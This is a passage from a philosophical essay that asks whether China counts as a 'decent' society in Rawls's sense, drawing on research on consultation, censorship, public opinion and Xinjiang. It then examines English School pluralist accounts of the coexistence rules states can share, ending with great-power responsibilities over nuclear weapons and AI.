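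If the people then overthrow the government and elect a new one, the new government can object that its citizens never agreed to the loan and received only a harbour. The bank could have charged more interest to cover this risk, or refused to lend. The neighbouring country had no such choice. To keep the machine from being built, it had to ask whoever controlled the territory, and it may have dismantled a machine of its own in return.

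An elected successor therefore cannot treat the ban as it treats the debt. It can ask to renegotiate the $4 billion, the inspectors' powers, or the share of the costs, but it should give notice and keep to the ban in the meantime, because its neighbour relied on the ban and the original danger is as great as before. Its case for renegotiation is weaker if the treaty expires or comes up for review after a few years, since the old rulers then committed fewer of the people who came after them.

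South Africa's experience after apartheid roughly fits this pattern. The white minority government had borrowed money in the country's name. It had also secretly built six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The black majority had no vote on any of these decisions. After the first election open to all adults, in 1994, campaigners called the old regime's debts odious and demanded that they be cancelled. Nelson Mandela's government paid them, partly to protect the country's credit. It also stayed in the nuclear treaty, and in 1995 it helped persuade the other members to extend it indefinitely.

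## Would China or any other one-party state count as decent?

Rawls gave a few historical examples but otherwise left readers to apply the criteria of decency themselves. China is a difficult case. Its consultative bodies resemble those he described, and its government has overseen one of the largest reductions in poverty in history, but the UN human rights office has accused it of detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale. A society must meet every criterion to be decent, so reducing poverty cannot make up for persecution.

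### Consultation in theory and in practice

The Chinese Communist Party organises itself by democratic centralism, a principle that Lenin developed for revolutionary parties. Members may argue about a policy until the party decides, but then everyone must carry it out, and lower bodies must obey higher ones. China's constitution applies the same principle to the state. In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) asked whether a reformed version could be legitimate by the standards of both contemporary Chinese political theory and Rawls's idea of a decent society. He examined how much pluralism a decent society can accommodate and which Chinese institutions might put such a system into practice.

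Rawls's guidelines suggest that the reforms would have to open discussion to people outside the party and give groups representatives who could oppose the leadership without losing their posts. The reforms would also have to let people keep dissenting after a decision is made, whereas under democratic centralism they are expected to stop.

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference is the closest thing China has to a consultation hierarchy. Its national committee has more than 2,000 members, grouped by sector, including eight minor parties, trade unions, women, ethnic minorities, religions, scientists and artists. Government departments must reply to members' proposals, but members cannot pass or block laws. This closely resembles Rawls's scheme on paper, but the party controls who becomes a member and which groups are recognised. An independent trade union or an unregistered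 church has no seat, and a Uyghur member who owes his place to the party can hardly press the objections that Uyghurs most want to make.

Since 2019 Xi Jinping, the party's leader, has called China's political system "whole-process people's democracy". Under this doctrine, people should not only vote but also take part in discussing, carrying out and supervising policy. Progressive International's *Building Whole-Process People's Democracy in China*, a sympathetic account, cites the restoration of Erhai Lake, where officials and residents argued at length before they reached compromises. It concludes that the Chinese process is in many ways more responsive and participatory than liberal democracy. That may be true of some local decisions, but there seems to be little open argument about who should rule. When the national legislature voted in 2018 on removing the two-term limit on the presidency,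 2,958 deputies were in favour and two against.

*Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren 2011) explains how an authoritarian government can consult people sincerely. It distinguishes democracy, which uses votes and rights to give people power over the decisions that affect them, from deliberation, which is communication that influences people by persuading them. Rulers can listen to arguments and change their minds without giving up the power to decide, as Rawls imagined the rulers of Kazanistan doing.

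*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) gives many local examples. Wenling, in Zhejiang province, has chosen residents by near-random selection to discuss the local budget. In Haining, also in Zhejiang, petitioners can choose a jury from a pool of a hundred people, forty of them ordinary citizens. The jurors vote on whether the petition is justified, and the authorities must announce the result on the spot. In 2005 officials dismissed citizens' juries for petitions as too idealistic, because they saw petitions as close to a national security matter. Ten years later, local forums were debating land seizures, demolitions and compensation.

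A Haining jury arguably goes beyond Rawls's standard, since its members vote. But party officials decide which subjects people may discuss, and they usually keep the discussion local. Baogang He and Mark Warren found that consultation was continuing to develop even as Xi tightened control over dissidents and universities. They think it could stabilise authoritarian rule or lead gradually to democracy, though in 2017 they considered democracy less likely. This local success matters less for a treaty than it might seem, because residents can question the compensation for their houses but have no comparable forum for questioning Beijing's promises to Washington.

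### Who gets an answer, and who gets censored?

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether local officials answer ordinary people. They posted a request for help on the web forums of 2,103 county governments. The writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that they were supporting his sick mother and a son at school, and that his residential committee had told him he did not qualify for Dibao, China's minimum income benefit. About a quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The others received it with one of three additions: that people in the same position might act together, that the writer would report the problem to higher officials, or that he was a loyal, longtime party member.

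Of the counties that received the plain request, 32 per cent replied. The hint of collective action raised the rate by 10 percentage points, and the threat to tell superiors raised it by 8. The mention of party loyalty raised it by 4, which could have been due to chance. The hint of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly.

These officials answered more often when silence might cause them trouble, whereas Rawls says that a government owes its people a reply. Elected politicians also respond to pressure and leave letters unanswered, so it would be unfair to disqualify China on motive alone. A more important limit is that the experiment tested a request for a benefit, and someone who asks for Dibao accepts the policy and wants to be included in it.

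King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, tested criticism more directly. Between April and July 2013 they had Chinese speakers write 1,200 different posts and submitted them to 100 social media sites. Some posts supported the government and others criticised it. Some concerned protests or people who had organised them, while others concerned ordinary policies, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. The censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to block or remove posts about the protest-related events, but it made no detectable difference whether a post praised or criticised the government. One of the events was a clash in Fujian between police and villagers whose land officials had taken for a golf course. (The researchers also set up a website of their own, closed to the public, so that they could ask the software company's support staff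 how to censor it. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users.)

The results suggest that the government tolerated complaints but not organisation. Later research suggests it was somewhat less tolerant of complaints than this implies. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined an earlier study by King and his co-authors and found that many of the posts in it coincided with official campaigns inviting criticism of policy proposals. The government may therefore still remove criticism it has not invited. *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) argues that censors treat challenges to the party's right to rule more harshly than complaints about public services.

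Rawls lets a decent society keep dissent within the framework of its common good idea of justice, which a defender of China could cite, but in his account groups do the dissenting. If a villager gets a poor answer about his land and then cannot gather his neighbours to complain together, he loses the main means of dissent that Rawls relied on. Shang, writing about non-liberal governments in general, treats systematic political censorship as a sign that rulers cannot justify their actions by their own society's standards. Censorship isn't proof of this, because a government may also censor out of an exaggerated fear of disorder. But Rawls required officials to be sincere, and censorship makes their sincerity very difficult to check.

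### How comments changed the 2023 rules on AI

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI services such as ChatGPT and asked for comments. It and six other central regulators issued the final version in July (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), writing for a Chinese law firm, say the regulators revised the draft substantially because of the feedback.

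*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the draft rules with the final version. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data were accurate and objective, but the final rules require only effective measures to improve the data. They also drop fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a three-month deadline for stopping a system from generating the same illegal content again, and they exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Sun and Zeng link the changes to comments from legal experts, research institutes with ties to the state, and companies including Baidu and SenseTime.

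This consultation changed what the law required, and the companies gained most from it. The draft had forbidden them to build profiles of users from what they typed. The final version dropped that ban and gave users a new duty to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Rawls's guidelines would have required somebody to speak for the users, and officials to explain to them publicly why they had lost the protection. The final rules also encourage China to take part in writing international rules on generative AI. Chinese negotiators who relied on a process like this one to learn what people want would probably know the companies' views much better than the public's.

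### How many people support the government?

If most Chinese people freely supported their government, that would be some evidence that they regard its laws as real duties and not just orders. Direct surveys suggest that they do support it. Harvard's Ash Center questioned more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 and found them generally happier with their government than before, although The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* gives reasons for caution. *Making the List* reports that 94.6 per cent of respondents in the 2018 World Values Survey expressed a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government.

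People may hide their opinions from an interviewer, so researchers use list experiments, which let respondents keep their individual answers private. Each person in one group sees three harmless statements and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.45, the difference of 0.65 means that about 65 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

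Two online surveys in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, asked the same questions directly and indirectly, through list experiments. About 94 per cent supported Xi when asked directly, but the list experiments put the figure between 65 and 70 per cent. Agreement that China's system of government is best was more than 85 per cent when people were asked directly and just over half in the list experiments. The list experiments also indicated that nearly 40 per cent would not join a protest because they feared repression. Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares these surveys with earlier ones, whose estimates of support for the national government or its leaders range from 62 to about 90 per cent.

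The estimates differ partly because researchers asked about different things, such as trust in the government and support for its leader. Even a list experiment may overstate support if people think someone is monitoring their answers online. But *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told the party was connected with the survey.

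Rawls did not make popularity a criterion of decency, and he was right not to, since a majority can be content with a government that persecutes a minority. People's opinions also depend partly on what censors let them read. Support from two thirds of the population, which is more than many elected governments have, makes it harder to claim that China's government rules by force alone, but it doesn't show that officials would answer a dissenter honestly.

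### Human rights and Xinjiang

China's strongest claim under Rawls's list of human rights concerns subsistence. According to the World Bank, the number of Chinese people living in extreme poverty fell by close to 800 million in forty years. Some of the economic growth behind this fall depended on workers with fewer rights than their neighbours. In *Justice and the Rise of China*, Wong (2017) describes household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home, as part of a state-enforced system of unfree labour in the cities. Wong concludes that Western countries cannot consistently extend liberal tolerance to China.

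The most serious accusations concern Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment based on Chinese laws and official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. The office found that the authorities had detained Uyghurs and other Muslims arbitrarily and on a large scale, and that this "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It also judged allegations of torture and sexual violence credible, and found credible indications that officials had used coercion to enforce birth control.

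China said in a long published reply that the assessment relied on disinformation from hostile forces. It said the camps were vocational training centres set up after a series of terrorist attacks, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the assessment. The vote was a diplomatic success for China, but the council did not examine the evidence.

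In September 2025 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, regretted that his office's talks with Beijing had not yet produced the progress needed to protect Uyghurs and Tibetans. In January 2026 a group of independent UN experts expressed concern about continuing reports that the state was forcing Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities to work. China rejects these accusations too. Outsiders cannot travel and interview people freely in Xinjiang, so it is difficult to know how much has changed since 2019.

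Rawls designed his short list of human rights so that non-liberal societies could accept it, and it includes physical security, freedom from forced occupation and freedom of religion. China therefore cannot answer these charges by saying that they impose Western liberalism. A decent government may fight terrorism by imprisoning people who plan attacks, but it may not do what the assessment describes, which is to detain members of an ethnic group without trial because of how they dress or pray.

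### Is China peaceful abroad?

China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam for about a month. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. This is a restrained record compared with those of most great powers, including the United States. China has shown the least restraint at sea. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources of most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and rejected the ruling. Its coastguard has since rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them.

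Taiwan is a harder question. Its 23 million people elect their own government, and the People's Republic has never ruled them. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out, and Chinese forces regularly rehearse a blockade. Beijing says that Taiwan is part of China and that any use of force would therefore be an internal matter. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which gives this argument some legal weight.

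Rawls, however, asks about peoples, and by his definition Taiwan looks like one, whether or not it has a seat at the UN. He would not have called every war against secession aggressive, since he denied that the American South had a right to secede to keep its slaves (p. 38), but Taiwan is not trying to subjugate anybody. If Taiwan is a people, China's threat to conquer it is incompatible with decency, even if China never acts on it. If it isn't, China could perhaps meet the criterion of peacefulness, though its conduct towards the Philippines would still count against it.

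### The Confucian case for hierarchy

A society can be decent without treating its members as political equals, and some philosophers argue that Confucian thought offers good reasons for political inequality. In *The China Model* (2015), the Canadian political theorist Daniel Bell defends what he calls political meritocracy, in which leaders rise through examinations and years of tested performance. He recommends elections in villages, policy experiments at the middle levels of government, and selection by ability and virtue at the top. He argues that voters often know little about policy and have no reason to consider foreigners or future generations. He presents political meritocracy as an ideal that China only partly meets, and admits that meritocracies are prone to corruption and may be hard to justify to people who have no chance of power.

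Tongdong Bai and Joseph Chan want more democracy than Bell does. In *Against Political Equality* (2019), Bai proposes an elected lower house alongside an upper house whose members qualify by merit, and he keeps the rule of law and basic liberties. Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), argues that nobody has a natural right to rule and that authority is justified by serving the people. He too would combine elections with a second chamber, made up of experienced public servants chosen by people who had worked with them.

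Kazanistan reaches Rawls's principles through Islam, and these books show how a Chinese society might reach them through Confucius and Mencius. They are much less useful for defending the present government. Bai's and Chan's proposals would end the party's monopoly, because voters could fill one chamber with its opponents. Bell's argument depends on whether the party promotes the best people. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012), found that connections to top leaders helped senior members rank higher in the party, but found no evidence that the party rewarded strong economic growth.

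### Vietnam and North Korea

One-party rule does not by itself settle whether a society is decent. Vietnam's National Assembly questions ministers on television, and in 2010 it rejected the government's plan for a high-speed railway. As Chen and colleagues note, Malesky and Schuler measured how responsive its delegates were by whether they raised local issues and mentioned their constituents, which would make little sense for a purely ceremonial parliament. Vietnam also does not threaten to conquer a neighbour, so its claim to be decent is stronger than China's, but the claim is still doubtful because the government imprisons bloggers and activists. North Korea fails every criterion. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2014 that its government was committing crimes against humanity, including in its political prison camps, and in 2024 North Korea sent troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine.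 Putting the two governments in the same category because neither holds competitive elections would ignore most of what matters to the people who live under them.

### Which verdict fits China?

Anyone who calls China decent today would have to believe the government's account of Xinjiang, regard Taiwan as an internal matter, and accept that groups are properly consulted when the party picks their spokesmen. All three claims are disputed.

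A more modest defence starts from Rawls's admission that actual democracies also fall short of his standard. The United States allowed slavery for decades under its constitution and helped to overthrow elected governments abroad. If it can be an imperfect liberal people, perhaps China is an imperfect decent one. Shang answers that liberal and decent societies usually correct such abuses through struggles at home, within a reasonable time after the abuses become known. Slavery is an awkward case for him, since ending it took a civil war, but his test is sensible.

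China sometimes responds to dissent as Rawls requires of a decent society. In 2003 a young migrant named Sun Zhigang died in custody in Guangzhou after police detained him for not having the right papers. Newspapers exposed the case, three legal scholars petitioned the legislature, and within months the government abolished that form of detention. This closely resembles the reform Rawls imagined in Kazanistan, where dissenters held officials to their own principles. But in 2023 a court sentenced one of the three scholars, Xu Zhiyong, to 14 years in prison for subversion, and a society that imprisons its critics cannot rely on dissent to correct its mistakes.

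China is potentially decent if we ask, as Angle does, about a reformed version of its system. That verdict depends on whether the party could let groups choose their own representatives, protect critics and end the abuses in Xinjiang while remaining in power. Rawls's theory doesn't rule this out, and Haining's juries show that local officials can accept real scrutiny. But the party may fear that people who could organise freely would soon ask for elections.

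Rawls's category of benevolent absolutism fits China badly, though it may seem a natural label for a government that provides prosperity without votes. A benevolent absolutist government respects human rights but consults nobody, whereas China consults quite widely on some subjects and its worst failures concern human rights. Shang proposes a further category, "delinquent states", for governments that observe Rawls's basic rights but systematically suppress dissent. This would probably be the most accurate description of China if the accusations about Xinjiang were false or if the abuses stopped.

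If the UN assessment is right, however, China is an outlaw state in Rawls's sense, since the term also covers governments that persecute their own minorities as a matter of policy. On the published evidence, his text best supports this verdict, whatever one thinks about Taiwan. The verdict is crude, because it puts China in the same category as Nazi Germany and leaves out the county official who answers a stranger's letter. It applies to the government and not to the Chinese people, since Rawls distinguished an outlaw state's leaders from its civilian population (pp. 94–95). It also doesn't settle what others may agree with that government, since a state without equal standing can still make useful commitments.

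## What rules can states share when they disagree about how to govern?

If the UN assessment of Xinjiang is right, Rawls's criteria put China outside the Society of Peoples, but other countries still have to share the air, the oceans and the risk of nuclear war with it. Scholars of the English School, a tradition in international relations, study how states form a society with common rules and institutions even when they detest each other's form of government. Pluralists in this tradition think states share mainly rules of coexistence, which limit what states do to one another without prescribing how they govern at home. Solidarists think states can also share and enforce standards of justice for individuals.

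Pluralists are willing to write rules with a government whether or not it is decent. The American legal scholar Brad Roth (2011), in a talk at Oxford about his book *Sovereign Equality and Moral Disagreement*, complained that the foreigners Rawls imagines are "altogether too easy to get along with". He said a working international order has to include people as they are, at least if nobody can overcome them by force without unreasonable human harm. Taken alone, that is an argument from convenience, and it would no longer apply once one side could win without such harm. Pluralists also have moral arguments, which start from what the common rules do.

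### Bull's society of states

Hedley Bull gave the best-known account in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that every society has three elementary goals: to limit violence, to see that people keep their promises, and to make possession reasonably stable. People need these things whatever else they want. A farmer can plan very little if someone may kill her tonight, her buyers may not pay and her neighbours may take her field.

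States pursue the same goals in their own way. They limit violence by restricting the reasons for war and the ways of fighting it. They keep promises by observing treaties, and make possession stable by recognising each other's territory. A monarchy, a democracy and a one-party state can all share these goals. Bull added goals peculiar to states, including each one's independence and the survival of the society of states. These can conflict, as they did when Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland in the eighteenth century, partly to keep the balance of power among themselves.

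For Bull, states form a society when they accept that common rules bind them and work together in shared institutions. These institutions are settled practices rather than formal organisations: diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers, and even war, since states sometimes fought limited wars to enforce the law or to stop one state from dominating the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union belonged to one society in this sense. They kept embassies in each other's capitals throughout the Cold War, although each hoped the other's system would disappear.

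Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape constant insecurity only by submitting to a sovereign, whom he called Leviathan. In *Taming the Anarchical Society*, Hall describes Bull's reasoning as Hobbes minus Leviathan, and considers it ingenious but flawed. One difficulty is that what is true of persons may not be true of states. Bull thought this difference supported his argument, because states are less vulnerable than individuals, who can be killed in their sleep. Nuclear weapons have weakened that argument by making states more vulnerable.

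### Rules for states with different purposes

In *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983), the American political theorist Terry Nardin explained more exactly what such states have in common by distinguishing purposive associations from practical ones. Members of a purposive association, such as a military alliance or an oil cartel, cooperate to get something they all want. In a practical association, members share only rules for dealing with one another, and each pursues its own ends within those rules. For example, a tanker, a trawler and a warship are going to different places for different reasons, but when two of them meet head-on, each turns to starboard.

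Nardin thinks international society as a whole is a practical association, though it contains many purposive ones. In *Middle-Ground Ethics* (2011) he adds that common rules are most needed when religious or material differences are deep. It follows that disagreement about government is a reason to have such rules.

Nardin (2000), in *International pluralism and the rule of law*, distinguishes rules that restrain independent states in their dealings with one another from rules that the powerful use to impose their purposes on the weak. He finds both in international law but counts only the restraining kind as the rule of law. A treaty that opens one country's ports to another's warships may be properly signed and still be a tool of force if the first country signed under threat of bombardment.

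Robert Jackson calls the shared rules a "global covenant" in his 2000 book of that name. He argues that every leader has the same duty to obey international law, whether their state is rich or poor, Christian or Muslim, democratic or not. He takes the main rules from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe signed. The first six of its ten principles concern sovereignty, borders, force and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Human rights come seventh, and Jackson infers from this order that states give them a lower standing.

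The inference is weak, because the signatories declared all ten principles to be of primary significance and said they would apply them equally. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon cited the seventh principle against their own governments. Jackson's argument from practice is stronger, since states have been much readier to defend each other's borders than each other's citizens.

### China's Five Principles

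Two decades before Helsinki, China proposed a shorter list. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence*, Premier Zhou Enlai first put it to an Indian delegation in Beijing on 31 December 1953. The two governments wrote it into the preamble of an agreement on trade and travel between India and Tibet the following April. The principles are:

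1. respect for each other's sovereignty and territory;
2. no aggression against each other;
3. no interference in each other's domestic affairs;
4. equality, and benefits for both sides;
5. peaceful coexistence.

Burma endorsed the Five Principles in June 1954, and the ministry describes the ten principles that Asian and African states adopted at Bandung in 1955 as a development of them. The ministry says the Five Principles apply to relations "transcending social systems and ideologies". China Media Project's *Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence* notes that Xi Jinping has called them the cornerstone of China's foreign policy. It adds that Indians usually attribute the list to both Zhou and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, though an Indian interpreter at the talks later gave Zhou all the credit.

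None of the five principles sets rules for how a state chooses its rulers, so they are almost purely pluralist. They also appealed morally to countries that had recently been colonies, because Europeans had often justified colonial rule by claiming to govern better. But the first agreement to contain the principles was about Tibet, whose own government was not a party to it. Equality between the two states that signed it therefore did nothing for the people whose trade and pilgrimages it regulated.

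China has not always kept to the Five Principles either. On 1 November 1956 it declared that socialist countries, above all, should base their relations on them. Three days later Soviet troops moved to crush the Hungarian uprising, and China approved. The agreement with India lapsed in 1962, and the two countries fought a border war that autumn. This record is a reason to doubt the governments' sincerity, but not to reject a rule against aggression. China's neighbours can also cite the principles when they complain about its conduct, since Beijing itself proposed them.

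### Why the rules matter morally

Bull wrote that order among all human beings is morally prior to order among states, so the society of states deserves support only if it serves the people in it. Pluralists give different accounts of how it serves them.

Jackson's answer is based on freedom and, as a reviewer for the Carnegie Council explains, draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that people exercise their agency by running their own affairs. Jackson treated the independence of states as a condition for this. He was especially wary of paternalism. European states had used a "standard of civilization" to decide which other peoples to treat as equals, and he regarded the end of that practice as a moral achievement. Over the twentieth century, states gave up their rights to make war at will, to conquer and to colonise. A former colony may still have a bad government, but foreigners may no longer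 claim that as grounds for ruling it.

Nardin appeals to independence in another sense, that nobody should be the unwilling instrument of someone else's purposes, and he applies this to peoples as well as persons. Like Pettit, he objects to domination even when it is benign, so a small country is wronged if a well-meaning neighbour can rewrite its laws at will. But a one-party government may dominate its own people in the same way. Nardin acknowledges this and says that law must respect individuals' independence to be legitimate, but he denies that an illegitimate government thereby loses its authority or its country's right to be free of foreign coercion.

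Roth (2004), in *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, offers the most careful argument. He starts from individuals who want to lead good lives and observes that they cannot do so alone. A cellist needs composers, instruments, orchestras and concert halls, which all need institutions that somebody must pay for and protect. Decisions about such things favour some ways of life over others, and no formula settles them, so each political community has to decide for itself. Roth concludes that its decisions deserve some respect from outsiders. Unlike many defenders of sovereignty, he does not rely on the claim that culture makes people who they are and that outsiders therefore cannot judge them.

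In his Oxford talk, Roth also draws on Immanuel Kant, by way of the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Kant thought that even good people would come to blows if each enforced his own view of justice, whereas James Madison wrote that no government would be necessary if men were angels. Roth calls states that claim to enforce universal justice both "untrusted" and "untrustworthy", and weaker countries still remember being conquered in the name of civilisation. A rule against imposing one's own idea of justice by force therefore protects people even when some of those ideas are right.

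This is a strong argument against letting foreigners decide, but it gives less reason to accept what unelected rulers have decided. Roth replies that sovereignty belongs to the whole population, which may overthrow its government for any reason. International law has traditionally presumed that whoever keeps effective control reflects the population's will, though Roth notes that states have sometimes set this legal presumption aside when soldiers removed an elected government.

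### The solidarist reply

In spring 1994 Rwandan Tutsis begged a Western camera crew to help them escape Hutu extremists who were about to kill them. The Carnegie Council's reviewer recalls the pictures and asks whether rescuing these people would have been paternalistic. If freedom justifies the rules, it is perverse to let them shield a government that is exterminating the people whose freedom is in question. The reviewer also thinks Jackson was too hopeful about ordinary people winning liberty by their own efforts.

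R. J. Vincent, whom Rawls cited on the right to subsistence, had already moved the English School in this direction. In *Human Rights and International Relations* (1986), he proposed a minimum standard for every society: a basic right to life that includes food as well as safety from violence. He thought governments of East, West and South could all accept it. He reserved humanitarian intervention for extraordinary oppression, so a government's failure to meet the standard would not generally justify war.

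Nicholas Wheeler's *Saving Strangers* (2000) set conditions for such interventions. There must be a supreme humanitarian emergency, force must be a proportionate last resort, and it must have a high probability of doing good. Wheeler's cases show the harm strict pluralism can do. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had caused the deaths of well over a million people. Vietnam had motives of its own and pleaded self-defence, but it ended the killing. Most governments condemned the invasion, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations.

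According to E-International Relations, Jackson renewed the pluralist case for caution in response to the interventions of the 1990s, while Wheeler and Andrew Linklater took the solidarist side. The two positions have since moved closer. In 2005 all UN members accepted that populations should be protected from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, with the Security Council authorising any use of force. The agreement adopted the solidarists' standard but kept the pluralists' procedure, which gives China and the other permanent members a veto. As Roth reports, a bloc of 132 developing countries had earlier rejected any "right" of humanitarian intervention, so states agreed on protecting people from atrocities without much trust in those who would intervene.

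Solidarists are right that a defensible pluralism needs an exception for mass atrocities, and Nardin makes one. But their argument is no reason to refuse coexistence rules. A government that wants to stop persecution abroad can still want the persecuting state to follow rules that prevent collisions at sea.

### A society of unequal members

States have treated each other much less equally than pluralists say. *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (Simpson, 2004) traces two exceptions to equality from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the war on terrorism: great powers have held legal privileges, and other states have been excluded as uncivilised, aggressive or criminal. At Vienna, the victors over Napoleon settled much of Europe's future among themselves. At The Hague in 1907, smaller states, with Brazil prominent among them, blocked a plan for a court that guaranteed a permanent judge only to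 the great powers. In 1945, the great powers gained a veto in the Security Council.

Moral arguments often supported the exclusions. Anderson, in *The Standard of Civilization*, quotes the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that kings had a right to punish grave violations of natural law even when neither they nor their subjects had been injured. Anderson reads this as a licence for European conquest. Bull had treated Grotius as the source of solidarism, and later critics, including Pasha (cited in *Bull's Political Vision*, 2017), argue that Bull himself dealt inadequately with the legacy of empire when discussing the Third World's demands for justice.

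Ranking states by power is different from ranking them by merit, although great powers have often done both at once. Pluralists oppose ranking by merit, so colonial history supports their principle, though it also contradicts the claim that states have always followed it. That history is a problem for Rawls too, because his test of decency also sorts societies by how they govern. Ranking by power is a problem for pluralists, because a rule that strong states write for weak ones may be unfair even if it leaves every constitution alone. China has been in both the weaker and the stronger position, as it was subject to unequal treaties in the nineteenth century and has held a UN Security Council veto since 1971.

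### How pluralism differs from Rawls's view

Pluralists admit far more governments. Nardin holds that a state's sovereignty depends on how people treat it, not on its moral legitimacy. Roth adds that this tolerance has limits, which have narrowed since 1945, and calls the result "bounded pluralism". States excluded Axis-style fascism at the start, colonialism and apartheid in the 1960s and 1970s, and ethnic cleansing in the 1990s. Exclusion has seldom been total. From 1974, the UN General Assembly barred apartheid South Africa's delegates, but the country remained a member.

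Nardin compares a criminal state with a citizen who commits a crime and loses some freedoms but does not become an outlaw, a person with no legal rights. A murderous government likewise can no longer claim that others must not interfere with its crimes, but it may still have that claim in other matters. On this view, the abuses in Xinjiang could justify condemnation and perhaps sanctions without affecting China's standing to write rules about reactors or shipping.

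Rawls hopes peoples will keep rules because they accept them as just. Bull was also less demanding about motives, and accepted that states obey from a mixture of self-interest, fear, habit and obligation. Nardin adds that a rule's being law is itself a reason to obey it, separate from morality and interest. For example, a government may keep to a fishing limit because it accepted the treaty, even if it thinks the limit is too strict and knows it could exceed it unnoticed.

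Rawls uses his short list of human rights to decide what outsiders may demand of how a government treats its own people. Roth describes human rights in international law as "obligatory but not compulsory", meaning that states must do what they have agreed to, but others usually may not force them to. So if a government has agreed to more than Rawls's list, pluralists can hold it to more than he would. China, for example, ratified the UN convention against torture in 1988, so critics can ask it to keep that commitment without asking it to become liberal.

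### A test for coexistence rules

Nardin's and Roth's arguments suggest four questions for deciding whether a proposed rule is a coexistence rule:

1. Does it concern something that one state does to others, including a risk it creates for them?
2. Could a monarchy, a democracy and a one-party state each comply without becoming a different kind of state?
3. Can each party defend the rule to the others without relying on an idea of good government that they reject?
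4. Must the states that wrote the rule obey it too?

A ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere is a good candidate for a rule that states can share when they disagree about how to govern. Fallout drifts across borders and gets into other countries' milk. Any government can stop such tests without changing its constitution, and it can defend the ban on grounds of children's health. It is less clear that the ban burdened states equally. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to it in 1963, after conducting hundreds of tests, and could go on testing underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve a monopoly. The ban still qualifies because the three countries also bound themselves, but China's complaint about fairness was reasonable.

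A duty to report accidents is a harder case because it reaches further into a government's affairs. If a reactor releases radiation that may cross a border, the neighbours need to know quickly to protect themselves, whatever they think of each other's politics. The reporting state needs engineers who dare to report bad news to their superiors, which a secretive government may not welcome. But it can set up a protected channel for them without holding elections or freeing its newspapers. The duty would go beyond coexistence if it required the government to tell its own citizens about every minor fault. That might be an excellent policy, but faults that endanger nobody abroad are a matter for domestic politics.

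States that disagree about how to govern cannot share a duty to hold competitive elections. Its supporters can argue that if democracies rarely fight one another, elections in one country make its neighbours safer. But the duty would regulate who governs rather than what the government does to others, and a one-party state could not obey it without ceasing to be one. Its rulers would also have to accept an idea of legitimacy that they dispute. States that already share that idea may still promise each other to hold elections, as members of the Organization of American States did in the Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001. Such an agreement is closer to Nardin's purposive association.

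An important rule can fail the test. The ban on genocide fails because a government can commit genocide entirely against its own people, yet almost every state accepts the ban, and it matters more than most rules that pass. Rules that pass can also be unwise, since states can agree on a limit that is far too weak.

### Do great powers have special responsibilities?

A rule that binds all states equally on paper may still depend mostly on a few of them. Jackson insisted on equal legal duties, but he also wrote that a great power has global responsibilities that smaller states do not. Bull made the great powers' role one of his five institutions, on the understanding that they would avoid crises with one another and limit their wars. His 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?" is about the United States and the Soviet Union.

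Later writers have taken the idea beyond war and peace. In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), Mlada Bukovansky and colleagues, including Wheeler, argued that states assign unequal duties to deal with problems that formal equality cannot solve, and examined nuclear weapons, climate change and finance. Shunji Cui and Barry Buzan (2016) extended great-power management to non-military threats. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013), Simpson returned to his book after the invasion of Iraq and considered how to constrain dominant powers when they threaten the rule of law, and when to use their dominance for some larger end.

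The same reasoning would give the United States and China special duties over AI, because they lead the technology and could do the most damage with it, but it would not let them do whatever they want. Bull thought that great powers keep their position only while other states accept it, and so must meet some of their demands for change. The United States and China could agree to limit their own most dangerous systems without asking anyone, but they would need other states' consent before restricting what those states may build.

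## When is it wrong to sign an agreement with a repressive government?

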